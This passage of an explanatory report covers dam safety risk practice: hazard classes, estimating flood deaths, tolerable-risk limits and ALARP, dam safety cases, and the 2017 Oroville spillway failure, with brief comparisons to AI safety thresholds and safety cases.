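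FERC now recommends two other methods for complicated systems. In a failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts with a component and asks what happens elsewhere if it stops working. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts with the unwanted result, such as "the gates don't open", and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. A fault tree for the two gates would immediately show that they share a power supply. But both methods still depend on the team knowing the parts and how they connect.

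FERC also suggests mapping the whole dam as a system. For each structure, the team considers what happens to the others if it works, if nobody can operate it, and if it fails and releases water. The team then adds human errors, from slips to deliberate rule-breaking. This should turn up combinations that a team working through one failure mode at a time would miss. FERC expects the approach to improve with use.

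The exercise has large gaps, though. It usually leaves out the owner's safety culture and the quality of regulation, and takes the operating plan as given. A semi-quantitative analysis typically doesn't estimate the risk of the interactions it finds, because FERC considers them too complex to assess without a full simulation. An owner's total risk figure can therefore omit a dangerous combination of faults that the owner knows about.

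## How does the harm a breach would do set the owner's duties?

A failure probability of 1.6 in 100,000 a year, as in the invented event tree, might matter much more for a dam above a town than for one above an empty valley. Regulators rated dams by the harm a breach would do long before most of them asked for probabilities, and many of an owner's duties still depend on that rating.

### The three hazard classes

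FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998) set out three hazard potential classes for American dams. If a low-hazard dam failed, probably nobody would die and most of the damage would be to the owner's property. The failure of a significant-hazard dam would probably kill nobody either, but it could cause wider economic losses, harm the environment or cut off services such as roads and power. A dam is high-hazard if its failure would probably kill at least one person, however little other damage it did.

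The hazard class rates only the consequences of failure, not its likelihood or the dam's condition, so even a new, well-built dam is high-hazard if it stands above a city. RecallCheck's *Dams by Hazard Level* counts 92,625 dams in the national inventory: 16,894 high-hazard, 11,360 significant-hazard, 60,343 low-hazard and about 4,000 without one of these ratings. Inspectors assess condition separately. In 2025, 2,522 high-hazard dams, about 15%, were in poor or unsatisfactory condition, according to ASCE.

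Before 1998, agencies used labels such as A-B-C, C-B-A and 1-2-3, and their definitions of "high" ranged from zero to ten deaths. The engineers who wrote the common definitions considered schemes with up to nine classes but kept three because so many regulations and databases already used three.

Engineers assign a dam's hazard class based on the worst realistic scenario. If a breach on a dry day would stay within the river channel but a breach during a flood would probably kill someone, the dam is high-hazard. If a dam's failure would bring down another dam downstream, its class must be at least as high as the downstream dam's. Engineers don't count the occasional angler or passer-by. They also don't lower the class on the assumption that people would be evacuated, because FEMA did not want emergency plans to become a substitute for a sound dam.

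### What a high rating requires

The federal definitions impose no duties themselves, and each regulator attaches its own. A high rating triggers stronger safeguards, much as a capability threshold does for an AI model. The Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) uses the probable maximum flood to set the height and spillway capacity of high-hazard dams, according to its *EP 1165-2-1*. FERC's independent inspections, held every five years, cover even small licensed dams if they are high-hazard. State and federal rules require an emergency action plan for both high-hazard and significant-hazard dams. Regulators also use the hazard class to decide which dams to inspect first and how often. *Hazard Potential*, from Hawaii's land department (DLNR), describes the class as a tool for setting priorities.

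These duties don't always lead to action. GAO found that 32% of the high-hazard and significant-hazard dams in a federally assisted watershed program were overdue for inspection in August 2024. On average, one state official oversees 190 dams. In California, failures at the 40 most hazardous dams could endanger as many as 1.5 million people, according to Planetizen's *CA officials have the power to fix the state’s riskiest dams* (2026). The state has 57 dams in poor condition but has never penalized an owner for breaking safety requirements, according to LAist's *Dozens of California dams need repair as El Niño winter draws closer* (2026).

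### Hazard creep

A dam's hazard class can rise without any change to the dam, because people may build houses, schools and day cares on the farmland below it in the decades after construction. Dam engineers call this hazard creep. The number of high-hazard dams in the United States has grown by 20% since 2012, mostly because of building downstream, according to ASCE.

Many dams more than 50 years old have spillways built for a 1-in-100 flood. Suppose a farmer owns such a dam, a developer builds ten houses in the valley, and the regulator raises the dam's class from low to high. The farmer may now need a far larger spillway, an emergency plan and more frequent inspections, and neither the developer nor the new residents have to contribute. Informed Infrastructure's *Dam Infrastructure Faces Off With Climate Change and Limited Funding* describes owners who bear this extra burden with little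 say and no financial help.

The owner should arguably pay, because it benefits from the stored water and controls the dam. But local planners, not the owner, could have kept the houses out of the flood zone. Public money covers little of the cost. ASCE (2026) cites an estimate of about $38 billion to repair non-federal high-hazard dams. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $585 million, less than 2% of that sum, for the federal grant program that helps their owners.

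### When one class is too broad

The high-hazard class starts at one probable death and has no upper limit. A dam above a farmhouse with three residents is in the same class as a dam that could kill 3,000 people, so many of the same rules apply to both. If a regulator can press for only one repair, the class doesn't help it decide which one.

Canadian provinces use more classes. British Columbia went from four to five (low, significant, high, very high and extreme) after a review of the 2010 failure of Testalinden Dam. The province's regulation sets minimum safety work for each class, as the Government of British Columbia (2023) explains to owners. Owners must review their dam's class every year, according to a companion sheet from the Government of British Columbia (2023), whereas the American guidelines suggest a review at least every five years. In Alberta's similar scheme, "extreme" means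 a breach would cause more than 100 deaths, according to the Government of Alberta's *Consequence Classification Ratings for Dams and Canals* (2019).

More grades distinguish a dam that threatens a farmhouse from one that threatens a town, but they also create more boundaries to dispute. Estimates of 95 and 105 deaths fall on different sides of Alberta's 100-death threshold, although nobody can predict deaths that precisely. A dam that could kill 101 people is in the same class as one that could kill 10,000. The grades also don't account for how likely the dam is to fail.

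Risk-based methods replace the grade with an estimated number of deaths. The Bureau of Reclamation, which analyses 360 high-hazard and significant-hazard dams and dikes this way, calculates the annualized life loss as

L₁ × P₁ + L₂ × P₂ + … + Lₘ × Pₘ

where Lᵢ is the number of deaths expected from failure mode i, and Pᵢ the yearly probability of that failure mode. If two dams each have a single failure mode with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and one would kill three people and the other 3,000, their annualized life losses are 0.0003 and 0.3. The agency can then require a lower failure probability where more people would die.

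### Estimating how many people would die

Engineers first choose a failure mode and the conditions at the time of failure, including the reservoir level, the season and the time of day. They then estimate how wide the breach would grow and how quickly. A concrete dam can fail almost instantly, while an embankment usually takes longer to erode.

A computer model then simulates the flow of water down the valley, using a digital map of the terrain, and calculates the water's depth, speed and arrival time at each location. The resulting inundation map usually shows the greatest extent of flooding at each location, even though places near the dam may have begun to drain before the flood reaches those farther away.

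To count the people at risk, analysts lay the flood boundary over census data, and in rural areas they may count houses by hand. The time of day can change the count a lot. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019) mentions a mill just below one dam with perhaps 400 workers on site during the day. Campers and anglers may also matter, although the hazard class mostly leaves out people who are passing through.

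The usual measure of flood severity is DV, the greatest depth of the water multiplied by its greatest speed. When Baldwin Hills Dam in Los Angeles failed in 1963, water 5 feet deep was moving at about 20 miles an hour, or 29.3 feet per second, which gives a DV of about 147 square feet per second. Most houses become at risk of major damage or collapse at a DV somewhere between 75 and 161.

Warning time depends on how quickly people act as well as how quickly the water arrives. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious and tell local officials, who then have to reach the residents. If staff recognise a failure an hour before the breach opens, the water takes 30 minutes to arrive, and deciding and alerting residents takes an hour, residents get 30 minutes' warning.

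Some estimates are much cruder. The simplest approach in a draft chapter by FERC (2014) is to count buildings on aerial photographs and assume that everyone in the flooded area dies.

### The Bureau of Reclamation's method

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Consequence Estimating Methodology* (RCEM, 2015) explains how the agency uses these estimates to predict how many people would die. It draws on about 60 past floods, many of them from dam failures. Two charts plot the share of people who died in each place against DV, one for places with little or no warning and one for places with adequate warning. The method doesn't define "adequate" as a fixed number of minutes, because 30 minutes might be enough for a small town but not for a city.

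The team divides the valley into stretches, finds the DV and likely warning for each, and uses the charts to choose a range of death rates. It must explain its choice, for instance by comparing the valley with similar cases. It then multiplies the rates for each stretch by the number of people there and adds up the results.

Suppose the invented dam has 1,000 people below it, all of whom would be safe if it held. With a death rate of 5%, a breach would kill 50 of them. Earlier warning that cut the rate to 1% would reduce the deaths to 10. The failure probability would still be 1.6 in 100,000 a year, but the annualized life loss would drop from 0.0008 to 0.00016. The dam would remain high-hazard because its classification doesn't take evacuation into account.

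A death rate in RCEM is a share of everyone who was at risk before the evacuation. At Baldwin Hills, about 16,500 people were at risk and five died, a rate of 0.03%. At least 1,000 people stayed behind, so the rate among them was at most 0.5%. A team that applied the 0.03% rate to those 1,000 people would predict less than one death, because it would count the benefit of the evacuation twice.

Using the charts takes a lot of judgement. For a DV of 50 with little or no warning, the outer limits of the death rate differ by a factor of more than 10,000, although the Bureau thinks the uncertainty for any one dam is unlikely to be that wide. No case with adequate warning had a DV above 1,000, so the curves are extrapolated beyond that point. When the Bureau introduced the method, it compared the results for 20 dams with those of its previous method and found them generally consistent. This agreement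 is only weak support for the new method because both rely on many of the same floods.

The main gap is that none of the cases involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so the charts include no example of one being evacuated within an hour or two. New Orleans in 2005 is in the collection, but 80% to 90% of the people at risk had left before Hurricane Katrina arrived. In such an evacuation, drivers could be stuck in traffic when the water came, and some might have been safer upstairs in a sturdy building.

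The Bureau of Reclamation's *Inundation Modeling, Breach Parameters, and Consequences (USACE Approach)* (2019) explains that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has many large dams above cities and that no past failures are comparable. The Corps therefore uses LifeSim, which simulates people as they receive a warning, evacuate by road and encounter the floodwater. Planners can also use it to improve emergency plans, according to the Corps's *Welcome to LifeSim*.

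The Bureau of Reclamation replies that a simulation needs as much judgement as its own charts and can be harder to explain. It also argues that repair decisions depend on the rough size of the death toll, not the exact figure. That is reasonable for a small town where the estimate is far from any decision threshold. For a city, even the rough size may depend on whether the roads jam, and the Bureau sometimes uses simulations there too.

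### Deaths the flood would have caused anyway

Engineers count only the deaths that a breach would add. If a flood would kill 20 people with the dam intact and 70 if it breached, the incremental life loss is 50. Repairing the dam could not save the other 20, so including them would exaggerate the benefit of the repair.

This can also reduce what an owner must build. Donnelly, writing about Canadian practice, gives the example of small dams during extreme floods, when the water below may already be so high that a breach adds little harm. A companion volume of FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* defines the design flood as the flow above which a failure no longer adds an unacceptable threat downstream. For some dams, that flow is smaller than the probable maximum flood.

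Residents can drown whether or not the dam breaks. In a USACE levee example, floods kill an average of four people a year in an unprotected area, and a levee would reduce this to one. In the flood considered, 60 people would die without the levee, five if it held and 75 if it failed. The levee's incremental life loss is the difference between the last two figures, 70. More people would die if the levee failed in that flood than if it had never been built, even though it saves three lives a year on average. Counting only incremental deaths would leave out that benefit and the five deaths that occur even if the levee holds. USACE estimates the risk of deaths both with and without a failure, while the Bureau's dam safety office deals mainly with the deaths a failure would add.

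### Emergency action plans and warnings

An emergency action plan lists the emergencies that could arise at a dam and what the owner should do in each, such as lowering the reservoir. It also includes inundation maps and procedures for alerting the officials who would order an evacuation. Owners prepare the plan with state and local officials, according to ASDSO. ASCE's *Dams* (2021) reports that 81% of high-hazard dams had a plan by 2018.

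Past failures suggest that warnings save many lives. The table uses figures from the Bureau of Reclamation.

| Failure | Warning | Deaths | Share of people at risk who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurel Run, Pennsylvania, 1977 | None, at night | 41 | 27% |
| St. Francis, California, 1928 | None near the dam, at night | About 420 | 14% |
| Baldwin Hills, California, 1963 | Nearly two hours, by day | 5 | 0.03% |
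| Quail Creek, Utah, 1989 | Several hours, at night | 0 | 0% |

The comparison overstates the effect of warning alone. St. Francis Dam broke suddenly and sent a wall of water down a canyon, and a storm made escape harder at Laurel Run. People far from a dam also tend to get more warning and a weaker flood. The area just below Baldwin Hills is better evidence. Police went door to door and helicopters broadcast the order to leave, and nobody there died even though the water damaged or destroyed many houses.

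A written plan doesn't guarantee a warning. The Bureau has found that officials are sometimes reluctant to issue one, partly because a false alarm could reduce public trust in them. At Teton, a live radio broadcast from the dam helped more than 30,000 people get out, as did church leaders who organised their congregations. Eleven people died, five of them from heart attacks or gunshots rather than drowning.

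Some people also ignore warnings or misjudge the danger. When Machhu II Dam in India failed in 1979, killing up to 10,000 people, some residents had stayed because they lived above the highest flood they had ever seen. At Teton and Lawn Lake, people who had reached safety died after going back for their belongings. Residents respond faster when a warning explains the threat, names its source and tells them when to leave and where to go.

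Someone also has to see the failure coming. The small reservoir at Laurel Run rose quickly during a night of extreme rain, when power cuts were widespread and telephones were unreliable. Most people in the valley below were asleep when the dam broke at 2:35 a.m.

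## When is a dam's risk low enough, and how is that argued?

After estimating how likely a dam is to fail and how many people would die, its owner must decide whether to reduce the risk. US federal agencies compare the estimate with numerical limits and then write an argument for or against acting. The limits are much the same at the Bureau of Reclamation, the Army Corps of Engineers and FERC, and in Australia and Canada.

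### Two limits on one chart

One limit, meant to protect individuals, is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The Bureau of Reclamation applies it to a dam's total chance of failing, from all failure modes together, which amounts to assuming that the most exposed person is always in the flood's path. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) apply it to the chance that a breach kills that person. This is usually lower than the chance of failure, because it allows for the hours the person spends below the dam and the warning they would get.

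The other limit protects society as a whole. Annualized life loss should stay below 0.001, or one expected death in a thousand years, so the allowed failure probability falls as the potential death toll rises. To meet this limit, a dam whose failure would kill 100 people needs a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 a year.

Engineers draw both limits as one line on a chart, with deaths along the bottom and the yearly probability of failure up the side. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten. The line is level at 1 in 10,000 up to 10 deaths, then slopes down to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths. Engineers plot a point for each failure mode and another for the dam's total risk. The further a point lies above the line, the stronger the reason to act.

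The Bureau explains the slope by comparing road deaths with air crashes. More than 100 people may die on American roads in a day without most people hearing about it, while an airliner crash that killed 100 would be international news. But the line allows a tenth of the probability for ten times as many deaths, so expected deaths per year are the same at every point on the line, and large disasters get no extra weight. A rule that treated one accident with 100 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with one death each would need a steeper line. The Dutch use one for chemical plants, which allows a hundredth of the probability for ten times as many deaths.

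An average death toll can also hide the worst outcome. In one of the Bureau's examples, a dam's failure would kill 49 people on average, but some ways of failing would kill 225. The Corps therefore also plots the yearly chance that a dam failure will kill at least a given number of people. The Bureau uses only the simpler chart because its decision-makers find it easier to understand.

### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

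The limit of 1 in 10,000 came to dams from British oil and gas safety, but it originated in nuclear power. In February 1988, five months before the Piper Alpha explosion, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a document comparing nuclear risks with other risks. HSE was responding to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station.

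HSE's guidance on nuclear power suggested that a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of death was about the most that any large group of workers should face for much of their working lives. It set the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a 1992 edition of the nuclear guidance classed risks as unacceptable, tolerable on certain conditions, or broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 after a public consultation, extended this framework beyond the nuclear industry. Australian dam engineers adapted it, and American agencies drew on both the British and Australian versions.

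The Bureau of Reclamation also had its own reasons for choosing the figure, which it set out in *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011). When Teton Dam failed in 1976, the Bureau's dams had about 10,300 dam-years of service, so one failure was a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per dam per year. The Bureau wanted every dam to have a lower failure rate than that.

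It also compares the limit with people's ordinary chance of dying. About 9 in every 1,000 Americans died in 2019, so an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 raises the average by only about 1%. Most of those who died were old, though, so the same extra risk is a proportionally much larger increase for a child.

If all 360 of the Bureau's dams and dikes were exactly at the limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year, one would fail about every 28 years on average. The Bureau considered its whole inventory and decided it could accept the combined risk if every dam stayed below the limit.

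Past failure rates are a questionable guide to what people will tolerate. FERC quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who objected that people had often been forced to accept past risks, so a standard based on them would mean "enshrining the injustices of the past in prescriptions of the future". FERC holds that society decides what is tolerable and that FERC acts on society's behalf. But France and colleagues considered the limits agency policy rather than public policy, because the agencies had set them without a public or political process.

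### As low as reasonably practicable

The British framework requires the owner to meet the limit and then keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far too much for what it achieves. Safety engineers call a risk reduced this far "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

FERC presents the limit and the ALARP rule as a balance between fairness and efficiency. Everyone is entitled to minimum protection, so an owner whose dam exceeds the limit must reduce the risk to that level whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below the limit, the owner may take cost into account. If the most exposed person's yearly risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, FERC considers it intolerable unless the owner has met the ALARP rule. Below 1 in a million, the risk is generally tolerable, though the owner should still look for improvements.

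ALARP has no formula. An owner weighs the money, time and trouble of a measure against the risk it removes, and considers accepted good practice and the concerns of the people affected. Suppose a $5 million filter would halve an annualized life loss of 0.0008. Over 50 years it would prevent 0.02 expected deaths, at $250 million per death prevented. If the same money would prevent 20 times as many deaths at another dam, an agency that owns both has a good reason to spend it there first. The people below the first dam would still face the higher risk, which is why the limit does not depend on cost.

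American agencies apply ALARP differently. FERC considers a risk tolerable only if it meets ALARP. The Bureau of Reclamation treats ALARP as a chance to recommend extra work after the main decision is made, and notes that the principle's place in American liability law is unsettled. France and colleagues found that the agencies' guidelines stressed ALARP, but saw no evidence that the agencies applied it consistently and in detail.

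### Very unlikely failures that would kill thousands

The sloping limit is hard to apply to a dam above a large city. If a breach would kill 10,000 people, keeping annualized life loss to 0.001 requires a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million a year. The Bureau's earlier guidelines extended the slope that far, and analysts had to extrapolate flood and earthquake curves well beyond their reliable range.

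The Australian National Committee on Large Dams solved this with a cut-off, a probability below which the limit got no stricter, however many people might die. It set the cut-off at 1 in a million in 1994 and at 1 in 100,000 in 2003. The committee argued that nobody could realistically assure a lower risk, and that many old dams could never meet modern standards. Without a cut-off, society would have to abandon dams it needed.

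The Bureau and the Corps instead followed New South Wales, whose dam safety committee treated a dam as a special case if its yearly chance of failure was below 1 in a million but a failure would kill more than 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues propose a limit in the same range in their AI safety case sketch, 1 in 10 million a year for 1,000 or more deaths.

The Bureau of Reclamation refused to set a probability below which nobody had to consider reducing the risk, because it did not want engineers to use such uncertain calculations to avoid a difficult decision. It also refused to set a death toll that would be unacceptable at any probability, because this could force it to remove extremely valuable dams. For dams in the special region, engineers and decision-makers had to weigh the costs and benefits of further protection carefully, possibly with public involvement, and consider adding backup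 defences.

The Bureau of Reclamation removed the special region from its chart in 2022. The limit is now a 1-in-a-million chance of failure each year for all death tolls above 1,000, and ALARP applies everywhere on the chart. The Bureau argues that dams with tiny failure probabilities would otherwise compete for money with much riskier ones. A dam with a 1-in-2-million chance each year of a failure that would kill 10,000 people now falls below the line, even though its annualized life loss is 0.005, five times the usual limit of 0.001. The Bureau still expects engineers to look harder for improvements as the possible death toll rises, so the safety of the people below such a dam depends largely on how seriously the Bureau takes ALARP.

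### The invented dam against the limits

The invented dam's failure probability of 1.6 in 100,000 a year is well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. A breach would kill 50 people, so the annualized life loss is 0.0008, just under the limit of 0.001. It would reach that limit if the team raised its estimate of the chance that intervention fails from 0.4 to 0.5. It would also reach the limit if the dam had another failure mode with a quarter of this one's risk, because the limits apply to the dam's total risk.

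If erosion is ten times more likely to start, the dam exceeds both limits. This change is one step on the scale that matches words to probabilities, from "very unlikely" (0.01) to "unlikely" (0.1). The failure probability rises to 1.6 in 10,000 and the annualized life loss to 0.008. Earlier warnings that cut the deaths from 50 to 10 would reduce the life loss to 0.0016, which is still above the limit, and would not change the failure probability. The owner would have to repair the dam or keep the reservoir lower.

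### The dam safety case

On the original figures, an owner who looked only at the chart would do nothing. The Bureau used to make decisions in much this way. When it adopted its limits in the 1990s, their developers warned that the case for acting on a dam just below the line was almost as strong as for one just above it. But the staff changed, and the Bureau came to treat the limits as nearly absolute. Engineers recommended action if the estimate was above the line and none if it was below, and managers set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. In 2011 the Bureau responded by requiring a written argument for every dam safety decision.

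This argument is the dam safety case. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Building the Case* (2019), another chapter of the federal risk manual, describes how engineers build it from simple arguments, each with a claim, evidence and reasoning. For example, they might claim that a dam's outer zone would catch any soil washing out of its core. The evidence would be measurements of the grain sizes in both zones. The reasoning would be that the sizes meet an accepted rule for filters, and that there were enough samples to allow for variation. A reviewer who accepts the measurements can still argue that the samples might have missed a badly built patch.

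The case needs claims about the load, the dam's response and the consequences. For the load, engineers might give the yearly chance of a flood that exceeds the spillway's capacity and say how many years of records support that figure. For the response, they might cite seepage measurements, strength tests or faults in the construction. For the consequences, they have to say where people live and how soon the water would reach them, and explain why the best estimate of deaths falls where it does within the range.

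All this is then reduced to three to five main contentions. A full analysis may cover a dozen failure modes, each with a dozen or more points for and against, and a decision-maker given all of them could easily miss the few that matter.

The Bureau gives the example of a dam on loose soil near an active fault. Boreholes about 50 feet apart show that the loose layer extends along the dam. Each year there is about a 1-in-500 chance of shaking strong enough to liquefy the layer, and a 1-in-170 chance of shaking strong enough that it might. About 1,900 people live less than two miles downstream, some of them in a trailer park that a breach would flood with 20 feet of fast-moving water. The engineers conclude that the risk justifies repairs, and they say their confidence is high.

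The Bureau estimates this dam's probability of failure at 0.0035 a year, but the calculation seems to count the strongest earthquakes twice, since the 1 in 170 figure already includes them. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 0.0027, or from 35 times the limit to about 27 times, which doesn't change the recommendation. The soil, the fault and the people nearby would justify repairs even if the estimate were much less accurate.

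A good case can also override the chart. The Bureau of Reclamation may leave a dam as it is when its risk is above the limit, if there are sound reasons to wait, and may order work on a dam whose risk is below it. This is less rigid than past practice, but an owner short of money could use the same freedom to excuse not fixing a dangerous dam.

The Bureau warns its engineers that the risk estimates in the case are "little more than index values", useful mainly for ranking dams. It also warns them not to use the case to justify a design or business decision that somebody has already made. This misuse is hard to detect in a finished document, because a team can choose its evidence to suit the conclusion. The flip charts from the risk analysis help reveal it, because the team uses them to record the evidence on both sides before choosing its numbers. The Bureau also forbids designers to leave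 out standard safety features merely to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the limits.

### Risk and confidence

The team must state in the case how confident it is, meaning how unlikely new information is to change the conclusion. It can be confident even when its estimates span a wide range. If a dam's annualized life loss could be from 0.000001 to 0.0001, even the highest figure is a tenth of the limit, and more study probably wouldn't change the conclusion. The invented dam's range could be much narrower but include the limit, leaving the team unsure whether the risk was above or below it.

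The Bureau of Reclamation and the Corps combine risk and confidence in a grid, which guides what to do and which dams come first.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above the limits | Second priority: collect data or do studies, then estimate the risk again | First priority: plan ways to reduce the risk, and take interim measures such as lowering the reservoir |
| Risk below the limits | Third priority: collect data and estimate the risk again, or possibly do nothing | Fourth priority: do nothing, or make sensible low-cost improvements |

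The invented dam is a third priority. Its owner could drill into the core to find out how easily it erodes, but the team should first check whether the answer could change the decision. It does this by recalculating the risk with a plausible high value for the uncertain probability, and then with a plausible low one. If 0.1 is a plausible chance that erosion starts, the dam could exceed both limits, so the drilling may be worthwhile. The team also has to explain why drilling is likely to settle the question.

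The Bureau's example of a third-priority dam is more than 80 years old. Its builders dumped coarse material from railway trestles and washed finer soil into the middle, and some of the trestle timber may still be inside. The ground beside the spillway has sunk, and crews have patched the road there several times. Staff have seen plumes of moist air on the downstream slope. But the dam has never had a significant seepage incident, and its large spillway can lower the reservoir fairly quickly. The engineers conclude that the evidence doesn't justify repairs yet, though an investigation could change that.

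The grid could be dangerous if owners followed it mechanically. A dam with a low estimate might stay near the bottom of the list only because nobody has studied it well. Where the estimate is extremely high, people could die while the owner waits for better data. A separate federal ranking scheme deals with the second problem by giving a very high risk with low confidence the same urgency as a high risk with high confidence. In both situations the owner should take interim measures while the studies continue. If direct evidence shows that a dam is failing, the owner must act immediately.

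### Who reviews the case and who decides

A group separate from the authors reviews the draft analysis and the case, and may revise the proposed actions. At the Bureau, the authors present their findings at a Dam Safety Advisory Team meeting. Officials with the authority to make safety decisions then accept or reject the recommendation, and senior leaders decide on costly steps such as restricting the reservoir's normal level. Particular officials and leaders are therefore responsible for the decisions, rather than the analysts who charted the risk.

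The Bureau of Reclamation's training course *Building the Case for Dams and Levees* (2019) lists five things these officials should receive: the dam's condition and ability to withstand future loads, the risk estimate, its uncertainty, the argument supporting it and a recommended course of action. The Bureau wants the technical team to argue for a definite recommendation rather than present a balanced summary. This makes the decision clearer, but it leaves the reviewers to look for the strongest opposing argument. The Bureau also regulates itself, so no outside regulator has to accept the result.

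A dam safety case mainly supports a decision about what to do next. France and colleagues thought the agencies should consider the broader kind of safety case found in other hazardous industries, which also covers the inspections, maintenance and other work that keep the risk under control.

### Do the limits give false precision?

Engineers can't measure risk precisely enough to distinguish an estimate of 0.0008 from a limit of 0.001. British safety consultants such as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize numerical targets in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The Bureau's experience supports part of the objection. It once had a higher threshold for "expedited" action, but several dams that exceeded it turned out to have much lower risks when engineers looked more closely. The Bureau abolished the threshold in 2011.

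Error bars did not solve the problem. The Bureau's charting template once calculated them automatically by adding up the low and high estimates for each failure mode, which doesn't always give the right range for the total. Staff came to regard the bars as objective science, and some hesitated to change them even when the bars didn't match what the team knew. Teams now have to choose the bars themselves.

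The best argument for limits is that agencies have to decide which of hundreds of dams to repair first. The older design standards only sorted dams into safe and unsafe, which gave agencies little help in ranking the unsafe ones.

The Bureau of Reclamation argues that an error of a factor of two or three should have little effect on its decisions. This is often true when ranking dams. Even if its failure would kill only 50 people, the dam near the fault has an annualized life loss more than 100 times that of the invented dam, so a threefold error could not reverse their order. But for a dam as close to the limit as the invented one, a 25% error is enough to change whether it meets the limit.

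If every team underestimates the risk of internal erosion by the same factor, dams with that problem stay in roughly the right order among themselves, but all of them look too safe against a fixed limit. If only one team does, its dam gets too low a priority. The Bureau of Reclamation doesn't expect full consistency between teams, so it sorts dams into five priority ratings that also reflect their condition, the team's confidence and whether the danger arises in normal operation. The limits are therefore more useful for deciding which dams to spend money on first than for declaring any one dam safe. In *Building the Case*, the Bureau accepts that "How safe is safe enough?" will never have a final answer, and its engineers revisit the decision about every six years.

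## What did these safeguards miss at Oroville and Edenville?

Oroville Dam in California had two regulators, eight safety reports by outside consultants and a recent failure mode analysis when both its spillways began to break up in February 2017. At Edenville Dam in Michigan, federal regulators had argued with the owners for years about extreme floods. The dam collapsed in May 2020 while the lake was still below the dam's crest.

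### Oroville, February 2017

The California Department of Water Resources finished Oroville Dam in 1968. The 770-foot embankment is the tallest dam in the United States. Beside it, a gated service spillway sends floodwater down a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long, which drops some 500 feet towards the Feather River. The emergency spillway was a long concrete sill above a natural hillside, and no water had gone over it before 2017.

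FERC required the department to hire outside investigators. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), six specialists led by John France, traced the failure to design and construction in the 1960s. The chute's concrete slab should have been at least 15 inches thick, but the drainpipes beneath it stuck up into the slab, leaving seven inches or less of concrete above them. The slab cracked along the pipes within a month. The department also relaxed its standard for the foundation during construction, and crews laid parts of the slab on rock that had weathered almost to soil. The steel anchors for holding the slab down went only five feet into this weak material. According to one interviewee, the main designer had come straight from university and had never worked on a spillway.

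On the morning of 7 February, operators were raising the flow to about 52,500 cubic feet per second when two workers near the chute heard a bang. The team thinks that water had forced its way through cracks and joints and lifted a piece of the slab. Fast water exerts a high pressure when it runs into a raised edge and stops. Measured as a depth of still water, that pressure is up to

v² / 2g

where v is the water's speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 miles an hour, or 88 feet per second, it equals 120 feet of water. A 15-inch slab weighs about as much as three feet of water, so a small part of that pressure, acting on the underside through a crack, can lift the slab unless its anchors hold. Once a piece had gone, the torrent dug into the soft rock and tore away more of the chute.

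The same chute had carried three times as much water in 1997. By 2017 its steel had corroded, its patches had worn and water had probably washed some soil from beneath it, so its earlier success was poor evidence that it would hold in 2017.

The department closed the gates and found a large hole in the chute. Storms were filling the reservoir, and neither way of releasing the water was safe. Flow down the broken chute would enlarge the hole and wash more debris into the river, where the debris could raise the water level and flood the power plant. If the reservoir rose, water would go over the emergency spillway. Managers tried to use the chute just enough to avoid that. On the evening of 10 February they cut its flow from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet per second, against the advice of geologists and dam safety engineers who had by then read the old geological records. The river at the power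 plant was already falling, which several of the people involved were surprised to learn from investigators later.

Water reached the top of the emergency spillway on the morning of 11 February. At its peak the next afternoon it was only 1.6 feet deep, and the flow was about 3% of what the spillway was meant to carry. But the water collected in channels and cut steep drops in the hillside, and these drops moved quickly uphill toward the spillway's sill. If they had undermined it, part of the reservoir could have escaped. At 3:44 p.m. officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The main dam held throughout, and by about 8 p.m. operators had lowered the reservoir below the sill by nearly doubling the flow down the broken chute.

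### Fifty years of missed chances

FERC also asked a panel to examine FERC's own oversight. *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) quotes notes from a September 1963 meeting at which the department's board of consultants agreed to leave the hillside below the emergency spillway unprotected. A geological report had warned the year before that weathered rock there would erode faster and needed protection wherever erosion would be critical. The designers expected the spillway to run about once in 800 years. The Independent Forensic Team thinks once in a few hundred years was more likely, given the rules for operating the reservoir.

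When operators first used the service spillway in 1969, large amounts of water poured from the drains beneath it. The designers had meant these drains to collect a little groundwater, but water was running into them through cracks in the chute. A department report called the flows "mystifying but probably not dangerous" and suggested asking the designers. The forensic team found no sign that anyone did. Inspectors kept recording the cracks and the flows, but soon treated both as normal.

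Between 1977 and 2013 the department repaired the chute at least five times, and some patches began to deteriorate within a year or two. It classed the 2009 and 2013 repairs as routine maintenance, so it did not send the plans to its regulators. The department mapped the cracks over several years after FERC staff suggested it in 1995, but nobody compared the map with the geology underneath. Inspectors often viewed the chute from the deck above the gates, from which they could see only its flatter upper part. A closer look would probably have changed little, since they already knew about the cracks and did not think they were serious.

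In the early 2000s, outside groups questioned whether the hillside could withstand a flow from the emergency spillway, and FERC asked the department to look into it. A department geologist answered in a 2005 memo that the spillway was "founded on bedrock that will not erode". The borehole records attached to the memo came from the sill rather than the hillside below, and even these showed deep weathering. As far as the forensic team could tell, FERC didn't notice the contradiction. A 2009 department study assumed three to four feet of loose soil over solid rock, although a table in the same study listed soil and weathered rock up to 36.5 feet deep.

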